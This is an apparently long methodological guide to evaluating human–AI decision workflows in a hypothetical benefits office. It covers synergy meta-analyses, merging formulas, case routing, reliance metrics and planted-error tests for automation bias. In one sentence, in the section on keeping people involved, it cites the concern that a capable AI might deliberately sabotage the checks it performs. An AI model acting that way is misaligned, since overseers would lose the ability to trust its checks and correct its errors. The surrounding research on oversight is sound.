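Synergy on average also doesn't mean that any individual has it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people managing stock with a language model's support beat both a fully automated system and people with only a conventional algorithm, but warns that such a result can arise without real synergy. For example, two caseworkers might score 70% and 94% alone, and a model 86%. If the weaker caseworker copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, their average rises from 82% to 90%, which also beats the model. But the weaker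 caseworker only matches the model, and the stronger one does no better than before. The office could get the same result by letting the model decide the weaker caseworker's claims.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most cited evidence on synergy, pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, each comparing the performance of people, an AI system and the two together. The paper puts accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

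| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combined against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combined against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

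The typical experiment showed augmentation without synergy, as did the benefits office's first trial. The result for creative tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task made the biggest difference. One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That skill would matter a great deal because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied. The hypothesis is plausible, but the analysis didn't test it.

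The average is a poor guide to what any one office should expect, because results varied greatly between experiments. The sample also reflects what researchers chose to try. Only three of the experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average of 0.22 has an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. As before, the combined workflow beat people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.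 Vaccaro et al. checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, though an AI auditor from a different developer found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30.

Better models may make synergy rarer, because the losses in the 2024 analysis came from tasks where the AI outperformed people, and AI now does so on many more tasks. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are weaker than those an office could buy today.

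*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens. In its model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI knows and the person doesn't, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The paper studies the mistake of double counting. For example, a caseworker reads a payslip and leans towards refusal, then becomes much surer when the AI also recommends refusal, although the AI only read the same payslip.

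The effect of AI assistance depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When there is little overlap, even weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, weak AI makes people's decisions worse and stronger AI improves them. With high overlap, assistance is never the best option, and an institution should switch directly from people alone to AI alone once the AI is good enough. In all three cases, AI alone eventually becomes the best option as it improves, because people still misuse its advice when they decide with it. That conclusion assumes that people never learn to use the advice better.

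### Whether people got a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 average is too pessimistic for this reason. They went back to its 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases. Only 10 papers gave participants the right answer after each case (outcome feedback). In the others, participants had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong.

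| Design | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, but someone who learns the correct answers can work out which explanations to distrust.

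The evidence for it is thin, however. Both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, and the last row is based on 24 effect sizes. The comparison is also across studies with different tasks and participants, and none used random assignment to decide who received feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause requires such randomized experiments.

Even if feedback works, a benefits office would struggle to supply it. Caseworkers hear about a wrongful refusal months later, if the claimant appeals, and they never hear about most wrongful grants. The office could instead have them practise on closed claims with known answers. But if it gives feedback during the comparison and none in daily work, the comparison will probably overstate how well the combined workflow performs in daily work.

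### Merging separate judgements by formula

The merged arm described earlier needs a formula that turns the separate judgements of people and the model into one answer. In the version used by Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, each party's judgement counts as positive or negative according to its answer and grows with its confidence. For a benefits claim, the score could be

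score = *a* × (caseworker's signed confidence) + *b* × (model's signed confidence)

with a grant when the score is positive. The office would estimate *a* and *b* by logistic regression on past claims with known answers. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.5. If a caseworker would grant with confidence 0.9 and the model would refuse with confidence 0.4, the score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the claimant gets the money. If the model's confidence were 0.8, the score would be −0.3 and the office would refuse.

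Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied when merging answers improves accuracy. They collected about 29,000 judgements from 145 people, who identified what distorted photographs showed and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same photographs. The researchers then merged answers from a person and a classifier, from two people, and from two classifiers.

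A person and a classifier often made the best pair, even when one was weaker than the other, because their judgements had a correlation of only about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers. This advantage held only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy gaps. When the gap was larger, two of the more accurate kind made a better pair. This comparison is between pairs, so it does not test for synergy. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both parties' confidence and correcting for their typical mistakes raised it to 74.8%. An office could record the person's confidence by adding one question to a form.

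Yáñez and colleagues tested their simpler formula on a task in which neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The models did slightly better than the experts, but adding a human expert still improved every team of models. When the formula ignored confidence, adding an expert no longer reliably improved the results. The researchers had deliberately picked models that were only a little better than people, and they expect people to have less to add to a vastly better model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports discouraging results for current models. Across several forecasting benchmarks, the models' errors did not differ from people's in the way needed for joint gains, and prompting the models to err differently had little effect.

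It would be convenient to have a formula that needs no past cases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no safe one exists, even if everyone's probabilities are calibrated. A caseworker is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the claims they call 60% likely to be eligible really are. The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns such probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the mix of cases, then it must always follow the same party, except where another party is completely certain. (At exactly 50%, either answer will do.)

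A small invented example shows what can go wrong:

| Claims | Caseworker's estimate | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 20% | Ineligible |
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Eligible |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Eligible |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | Ineligible |

The caseworker and the model are both calibrated. The caseworker gives 25 claims a 60% chance of being eligible, and 15 of them are. The other 75 claims get a 20% chance, and 15 of those are eligible too. The model's estimates have the same breakdown, and each party alone gets 75 of the 100 claims right. Averaging their estimates puts the 30 disputed claims at 40%, so the office refuses them all and gets only 60 of the 100 right, which is worse than either party alone. Following whoever is more confident gives the same result.

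Granting every claim that either party would grant gets 90 right here. The same rule would get 60 right in an office where eligible and ineligible were swapped and every estimate was subtracted from 100%. The office can't tell which situation it is in from the estimates alone, but it can check its own records to see who tends to be right when the two parties disagree.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't mean that merging usually fails. Steyvers and Yáñez's formulas avoid this limit by learning from cases with known answers, and they should keep working as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The exception for certainty suggests another arrangement, where one party decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues compare this to tennis, where software makes line calls. Being 95% sure isn't enough to overrule, because a party that is right 95% of the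 time overall may be right much less often when the other disagrees.

### Sending different cases to different workflows

An institution can decide in advance whether a person or the AI judges each case, instead of merging two judgements on every case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

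The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online participants were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with five or six people per sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and the majority vote 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by

280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

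to 89.3%. People who were clearly worse overall improved the result, because the AI's own confidence showed where they were better. The gain is probably a little too high, since the researchers picked the 62% threshold from those that did best on the same sentences.

They also gave people help with the difficult sentences. When participants saw the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of those participants had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the increase. In a later round, the average unaided participant scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did harm. Dividing the sentences between people and AI still worked, with 90.3% accuracy.

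Economists have reached similar conclusions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy for fact-checking was to let AI settle the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people along with its prediction. Almost all the gain came from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the prediction. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar concluded that the best design gives each case to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice, unless people can learn to use the advice properly.

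Suppose the benefits office's model reports its confidence, and the 1,000 closed claims divide like this:

| | Model right | Existing process right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 claims where the model is confident | 740 | 725 |
| 200 claims where it is unsure | 130 | 155 |

If the model decides the first group and staff decide the second, the office gets 740 + 155 = 895 claims right. That is only five more than with advice on every claim, and chance could easily explain the difference. But staff would read 200 files instead of 1,000.

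The drawback is that nobody checks the 60 claims the model gets wrong with high confidence. The office should therefore also send staff a random sample of the high-confidence claims, mixed in with the others. The sample also gives caseworkers practice on ordinary claims, which they may need if Bainbridge is right that skills fade without use. The office should set the confidence threshold using claims outside the test, as with the weights in a merging formula.

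### Turning the results into a choice

The best workflow depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in the bail trial. Let *w* be how many wrongful grants are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The loss from a workflow is then

loss = *w* × wrongful refusals + wrongful grants

The table applies this to the closed claims. Its last row is a division of labour in which the model can grant a claim but only people can refuse one, so the 370 claims that the model would refuse go through the existing process. (The row assumes that, of the 40 claims both got wrong, 15 were eligible and 25 were not.)

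| Workflow | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Loss if *w* = 1 | Loss if *w* = 2 | Files staff read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Model alone | 75 | 55 | 130 | 205 | 0 |
| Existing process with advice | 55 | 55 | 110 | 165 | 1,000 |
| Model grants, people decide the rest | 15 | 110 | 125 | 140 | 370 |

With equal weights, giving staff advice on every claim is best, but its advantage over the existing process disappears once *w* passes 25 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.7. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, the best workflow is to let the model grant claims and have staff decide the rest, which also saves nearly two thirds of the reading. This workflow makes more errors in total than the existing process, so an office that looked only at accuracy would reject it. The figures assume that staff would decide the 370 remaining claims as they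 did before. Staff may start refusing more once they realise that they see only claims the model would have refused, so the office would have to test this workflow before adopting it.

The calculation should also include staff time. Suppose each file takes half an hour, a wrongful grant does $1,000 of harm and *w* is 2. Replacing the existing process with the model alone would save 500 hours per 1,000 claims and do $45,000 more harm, which is worthwhile only if an hour of staff time is worth more than $90. A manager who chooses a workflow implicitly accepts some price for leaving a family without money. Many people will dislike setting such a price, but writing it down lets others challenge it.

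Accountability is harder to quantify, and it may rule out some workflows before their results are compared. The law may forbid refusing a claim unless a person has considered the refusal. A claimant also needs reasons for the decision and access to someone with the authority to change it. A caseworker's name on the letter doesn't provide accountability if the caseworker had only 40 seconds to approve the model's proposal.

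The office should write down its decision rule before it sees any results. With four workflows and half a dozen measures, almost any workflow that someone favours will come first on at least one measure. For example, the office might adopt the advice if the interval rules out a loss of accuracy of more than 2 points and wrongful refusals rise by no more than 10 per 1,000 claims, and otherwise keep the existing process. Here, wrongful refusals rose by 15 per 1,000, so the office would keep its existing process and perhaps change how supervisors use the advice before testing again. Researchers do the equivalent when they register a plan. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used a first round of their experiment to work out which policies to compare, then registered those policies before testing them on 2,000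 new participants.

### Keeping people when the model scores higher

A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis made the main argument for keeping people involved in decisions, in comments published as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee wrote that algorithms often beat people on average, but institutions insist on human involvement because they worry about rare, serious failures. In software, an error rate of even 0.1% can be crippling. Comparing averages doesn't capture the benefit of having people guard against such failures. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in their final version and recommend measures that weight errors by severity.

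There are other reasons to keep caseworkers involved. A flaw in the model affects every similar claim at once, whereas a caseworker's odd habit affects only the claims that person handles. Claimants can also tell a person things that the forms don't cover. Jain and colleagues, who write about supervising AI systems, add that human values change and that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checks it carries out. An office that dismisses its caseworkers will also find it hard to return to human decisions if the model fails.

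But human involvement also does harm. In the office's first trial, caseworkers overruled the model on 100 claims and were wrong on 60, so some claimants got the wrong decision only because a person had the final say. Slow decisions hurt people too. The argument from rare failures also depends on people catching them. That is far from obvious, because Skitka's students followed most of an aid's wrong instructions even with the correct readings in front of them. If people don't catch the serious errors, the office is paying for human review that doesn't prevent them.

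This is largely a factual dispute, which an office can investigate by counting serious errors separately and giving staff some deliberately wrong advice to see what they catch, as a later section describes. If staff catch a good share of the serious errors, keeping them in the workflow may be worth losing a few points of average accuracy. If they don't, the office should move them to work where they do more good, such as hearing appeals or talking to claimants whose files are incomplete.

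### Repeating the comparison

Suppliers often replace their models, and each new model needs a new comparison, even if it is more accurate. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research in which an update that improved an AI's predictions could still make its users perform worse by increasing their overreliance.

A cheap first step is to run the new model on stored claims with known answers, provided the supplier hasn't trained on them, and rebuild the joint table. Suppose the new model gets 900 of the closed claims right, up from 870:

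| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process right | 840 | 40 | 880 |
| Existing process wrong | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model now gets 30 more claims right, but always choosing correctly between it and the existing process would get 940 right, down from 960, because the model now shares more of its mistakes with staff. Staff with advice previously got 890 right, so they would need another 10 to match the model's 900. Choosing well between the two could add at most 40 more. The office would have to run the combined workflow again to find out whether staff with advice can now do better than the model alone.

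## Measuring reliance case by case

In the benefits office's first trial, caseworkers accepted wrong advice on 100 claims. How much harm this did depends on how they would have decided without the advice. At one extreme, they would have got all 100 wrong anyway, and the model's only effect was to correct 40 other mistakes. At the other, they would have got all 100 right, and the model corrected 140 mistakes while causing 100 new ones. The score rises from 800 to 840 either way, so the office can't tell from its totals which happened.

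It can find out with the two-step protocol, in which people decide before they see the advice. Suppose staff who have not seen the 1,000 closed claims decide each one, and supervisors recheck refusals as usual. The staff then see the model's recommendation and may change their decision. To keep the earlier figures, suppose their first decisions are right on the same 880 claims that the existing process got right, and their final decisions are right on 890.

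### Agreement, switching and trust

A common measure of reliance is how often people's final decisions match the AI's advice. In the office's test, they match on 894 of the 1,000 claims. But the first decisions, made before anyone had seen the advice, already matched on 830, so the advice did not cause most of this agreement. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, report a similar gap among 274 endoscopy specialists and trainees. Their final diagnoses agreed with a simulated AI's 81% of the time, although they changed only 8% of their diagnoses after seeing its advice.

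The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which people move to the AI's answer, so it leaves out the coincidental agreement. Here it is 64 of 170, or 38%. But it counts useful and harmful switches alike. Staff would have scored 944 if all 64 switches had been from a wrong answer to a right one, and 816 if all had been from right to wrong. The switch rate and the agreement rate would be the same in both cases.

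Trust questionnaires have a similar flaw, because an evaluator can't tell from higher trust alone whether decisions have improved. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy accepted more of its useful corrections but also abandoned more of their own correct answers.

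### The eight combinations

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review studies of reliance and set out three schemes for labelling them. Here they are with the office's claims:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Claims | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
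|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 43 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 37 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 27 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
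| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 790 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional scheme ignores the first decision, as the breakdown of the first trial did.

Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness scheme keeps only the four rows in which the first decision and the advice disagree. When the two agree and the person sticks with the answer, nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on.

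Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, proposed the dominance scheme to measure how much a technology influences people's judgement, for better or worse. It labels all eight rows, using "beneficial" if the final decision is right and "detrimental" if it is wrong. A caseworker who corrects a mistake after seeing good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although most people would simply say the caseworker listened to the advice.

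Two rows are empty because nobody in this example drops an answer that the model has confirmed. Real people sometimes do, especially when there are more than two possible answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert trivia players who competed in teams with AI assistants. The teams still reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AI started with it.

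### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four rows into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that people keep when the advice is wrong. For the office:

relative AI reliance = 37 ÷ (37 + 43) = 37 ÷ 80 ≈ 46%

relative self-reliance = 63 ÷ (63 + 27) = 63 ÷ 90 = 70%

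Adding the 790 claims that staff and the model both got right gives the final score, 790 + 37 + 63 = 890.

The same four numbers explain how the combined workflow compares with the other two. Measured against the existing process, staff gained 37 corrections and lost 27 right decisions, for a net gain of 10. Measured against the model alone, they gained the 63 claims on which they rightly held out and lost the 43 on which they wrongly did, for a net gain of 20. Synergy requires both differences to be positive. (Schemmer and colleagues' formula for it checks only the second.)

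Neither rate means much by itself. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the model scores the reverse. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements would score about 30% and 70%. Random switching always makes the two rates add up to about 100%, so a higher sum suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. The sum for the office's staff is 116% (95% interval about 102% to 131%), so they probably have this ability but may not have much of it.

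Even after 1,000 claims, each rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way, because only the 170 disagreements count. A caseworker who handles 50 claims will disagree with the model on eight or nine, far too few for a manager to judge that person's reliance. Adding deliberately wrong advice, which the next section covers, produces more disagreements.

In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. These add up to 101.5%, close to the 100% expected from random switching. Participants who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI scored 38.9% and 69.5%, which add up to 108.4%. The increase in relative AI reliance was only just significant, and the decrease in relative self-reliance could easily be due to chance.

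The task made discernment hard to measure. Participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so they had little basis for judging the advice. Schemmer and colleagues also chose the reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy got half of them wrong, and they didn't tell participants the AI's accuracy. By the standard Hullman and colleagues proposed for such experiments, the low rates are not evidence of bad judgement.

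Experts can rely too little on AI, although evaluators usually look for overreliance. Campagner and colleagues analysed the diagnoses of 12 radiologists who read knee scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists almost never dropped a right diagnosis because of wrong advice, but they also rarely used correct advice to fix a wrong one. The study's figures imply that correct advice left roughly six wrong diagnoses unchanged for each one it corrected.

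An analysis that leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree will miss those where agreement made the person stick with a mistake. Each trivia team saw answers from two AI assistants. When one assistant repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team passed over the right answer 64.5% of the time. In the benefits office, a model that agrees with a caseworker's wrong decision might similarly discourage the caseworker from rereading the file.

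Campagner and colleagues try to capture this by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They count agreement as appropriate reliance if confidence rises when the person and the model are both right, or falls when both are wrong. The second condition is too strict, because someone who hears that an 87% accurate model agrees with them should normally become more confident, and can't know that this claim is one of the 40 that both got wrong. The confidence ratings are still worth collecting, because a large rise on those 40 claims would mean that mistakes had become harder to correct.

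### Several overreliance rates from one set of decisions

By the traditional count, the office's staff accepted 67 of 130 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 52%. This sounds as if the model misled people half the time it was wrong. But on 40 of the 67 claims, staff had already made the same mistake themselves. An evaluator can describe the same behaviour in at least four ways:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
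|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that staff accepted | 67 ÷ 130 | 52% |
| Right first decisions that wrong advice overturned | 27 ÷ 90 | 30% |
| Overturned decisions as a share of all disagreements | 27 ÷ 170 | 16% |
| Overturned decisions as a share of all claims | 27 ÷ 1,000 | 2.7% |

Raees and Papangelis use the first definition in their comparison of the schemes and the third in their appendix. Gor and colleagues report overreliance of only 1.7% among the trivia teams, but a reader can't compare that with another study's figure without checking both denominators.

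For the benefits office, the first two rates measure different things. If the caseworkers' job is to catch the model's mistakes, the 52% matters because it is the share they missed, and a claimant who loses money is harmed regardless of who made the mistake first. The 30% is the better measure of how the advice affected caseworkers' judgement. An office that read the 52% as evidence of blind deference might spend money on warnings about automation bias, even though 40 of the 67 errors were on claims that staff also got wrong without help.

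Researchers have not settled on a measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, published from 2020 to 2025, that measured it from people's decisions. Ten used the traditional scheme, ten the appropriateness scheme and two the dominance scheme. Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people, mostly crowd workers, and seven studies simulated the AI. About half of the studies state that their participants had no particular expertise or stake in the task. The reliance rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how an experienced caseworker would treat advice about a real family's income, so an office needs to measure its own.

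### When the answer is an amount

Some decisions are estimates, such as how much a self-employed claimant earns. The usual measure for these is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker puts a claimant's monthly earnings at $1,200, the model's estimate is $1,600, and the caseworker settles on $1,300. The weight is 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, splitting the difference gives 0.5, and adopting the model's figure gives 1. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints the fraction upside down.)

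Like the switch rate, the weight measures how much the advice changes a decision, not whether the decision improves. If the claimant really earns $1,500, the caseworker's error has fallen from $300 to $200, but if the true figure is $1,100, it has risen from $100 to $200. The evaluator should therefore also report the errors before and after the advice.

An average weight can still show whether people rely too little on the model overall. If the caseworker's and the model's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on the model's estimate is the caseworker's squared typical error divided by the sum of both squared errors. When the caseworker's typical error is twice the model's, the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The final estimates would then have a typical error about 0.9 times the model's own, compared with about 1.5 times at a weight of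 0.25.

The weight becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. A caseworker who moves $20 towards advice $10 away gets a weight of 2. For yes-or-no decisions, the weight in any disagreement is either 0 or 1, so its average is the switch rate.

### Following the model too rarely, or on the wrong claims

Staff can fall short of the best possible score because they follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or because they follow it on the wrong claims. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes.

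To get the maximum of 960 claims right, an ideal decision-maker would follow the model in 80 of the 170 disagreements, or 47%. The office's staff followed it in only 64. Guo and colleagues' method is to ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if limited to the same 64. The answer is to spend all 64 on claims where the model is right, which gives 790 + 64 + 90 = 944. The loss then splits into two parts:

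reliance loss = 960 − 944 = 16 claims

discrimination loss = 944 − 890 = 54 claims

Guo and colleagues express these losses as shares of the largest possible gain from combining the two, which here is 960 − 880 = 80 claims. The losses are 20% and 68% of that gain, and staff achieved the remaining 12%.

By this measure the staff rely on the model slightly too little, even though the traditional scheme gives them a 52% overreliance rate. They rejected good advice in more cases than they accepted bad advice. Telling them to trust the model more, or less, would not help much, because over three quarters of the loss comes from following it on the wrong claims. Showing them where the model tends to fail, for instance on payslips it can't read, would be more useful.

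No real person could reach 960, because that score relies on hindsight. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker uses only the available information. Suppose the only useful clue is the type of claim. Of the 170 disputed claims, 100 involve self-employment, and staff are right on 65 of them. The other 70 involve residence documents, and the model is right on 45 of them. The best policy is to side with staff on self-employment claims and with the model on residence claims, which gets 790 + 65 + 45 = 900 claims right. Staff with advice are then 10 claims short of the best achievable score, rather than 70.

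Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper limit from individual outcomes and a lower limit from groups of similar cases. An office should do the same before blaming anyone for discrimination loss.

They also reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. In another experiment, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even choosing perfectly between its answers and theirs would barely have beaten the AI alone, so there was little chance of finding synergy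 however well people used the advice.

The method assumes that the final decision is either the person's first answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit estimates or decisions where people find a third answer. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the two losses are hard to address separately in practice. A training course that helps caseworkers recognise the model's mistakes will probably also change how often they follow the model's advice.

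### Does the first decision change the final one?

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, the weight of advice and Guo and colleagues' split all require people to make a first decision before seeing the AI's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed experiments showing that asking for this decision can make people less likely to accept the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues concede this. They suspect it partly explains why their participants took so little good advice, and they call their measure an approximation of real behaviour. Guo and colleagues found some evidence of it in the third experiment they reanalysed, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who decided before seeing the AI's advice followed it at closer to the ideal rate than those who saw it from the start, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A two-step test may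 therefore make an office look less prone to overreliance than it is when staff see the advice from the start.

An office that plans to show advice from the start can test that arrangement directly by comparing it with a separate group that gets no advice. It runs the model silently for the second group and splits the results by whether the advice was right. If the two groups decide the same 1,000 claims and perform like the staff in the example, the results are:

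| | Right without advice | Right with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 claims where the model is right | 790 | 827 | +37 |
| 130 claims where the model is wrong | 90 | 63 | −27 |

Nobody has to record a first decision, and the office learns how much the advice helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. But these are net figures, so the loss of 27 could mean that wrong advice overturned 27 right decisions, or that it overturned 35 and led people to look more closely and correct 8 others. The office also can't tell from the comparison which decisions the advice changed.

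To study individual claims, the office needs a substitute for the missing first decision. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting it with a separate model trained on decisions that people made without AI. For closed claims, the office could use the archived decision, but staff often disagree with each other even without advice. If unaided colleagues would have corrected 20 of the 80 mistakes that the model also corrects, only 17 of the 37 corrections are due to the model.

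The office could also send a random tenth of claims through the two-step protocol and show the advice from the start on the rest. If the two groups are similarly accurate when the advice is right, and also when it is wrong, then asking for a first decision probably hasn't changed much, and the office can use the two-step rates. Only about 13 in every 100 claims get a wrong recommendation, so this check needs several thousand claims to be convincing.

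Advice can also be useful without changing any decision. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI for clinicians focus on trust, reliance and task performance, and so miss other ways AI helps them. In the benefits office, the model's flag might help a caseworker find the relevant payslip ten minutes sooner. The claim would stay in the same row of the eight-way table, so the office would notice the benefit only if it also timed the work.

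## Testing for automation bias with planted errors

Ordinary casework gives an office little evidence about how its staff respond to wrong advice. The benefits office's model was wrong on 130 of the 1,000 closed claims, so a caseworker who decides 50 claims will see about six or seven wrong recommendations. With a later model that is wrong on only 2% of claims, the same caseworker will see about one. The office also can't tell which recommendations were wrong until someone reviews the files. Many of the model's errors are on hard claims, which people often get wrong without any advice.

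An evaluator can test for automation bias by planting errors, which are recommendations deliberately made wrong on claims with known answers. The evaluator knows where every error is, and can choose how many there are, how serious they are and whether the file contains the evidence to expose them. Skitka's cockpit experiments used this method, with an aid that failed on 12 of 100 events.

### Building the test

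The best planted errors imitate the AI's own mistakes. The office has 130 of these from the closed claims and can copy their patterns, such as reading a weekly wage as a monthly one. Absurd errors are no use, because catching them takes no judgement. The file must also contain something that contradicts the AI's advice, or a caseworker who accepts that advice has done nothing wrong. Some errors should be omissions, where the AI fails to flag a missing document.

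Most of the advice should be correct, including the first few recommendations, so that caseworkers treat the model as they would a working system. Six wrong recommendations among 40 would give an error rate of 15%, close to the model's usual 13%.

The office also needs to know how often caseworkers would make the same mistakes without advice. It could choose 12 claims for planted errors and divide 20 caseworkers into two groups. One group would get wrong advice on the first six claims and no advice on the other six, and the second group would get the reverse. Everyone would also decide 34 claims with correct advice. At half an hour per claim, the 46 claims would take each caseworker about three days.

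Suppose the caseworkers accept the wrong advice in 24 of 120 decisions, or 20%. Without advice, they make the same mistakes in 12 of 120, or 10%. The advice accounts for only the difference of 10 percentage points. The office should also report how often caseworkers reject correct advice, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

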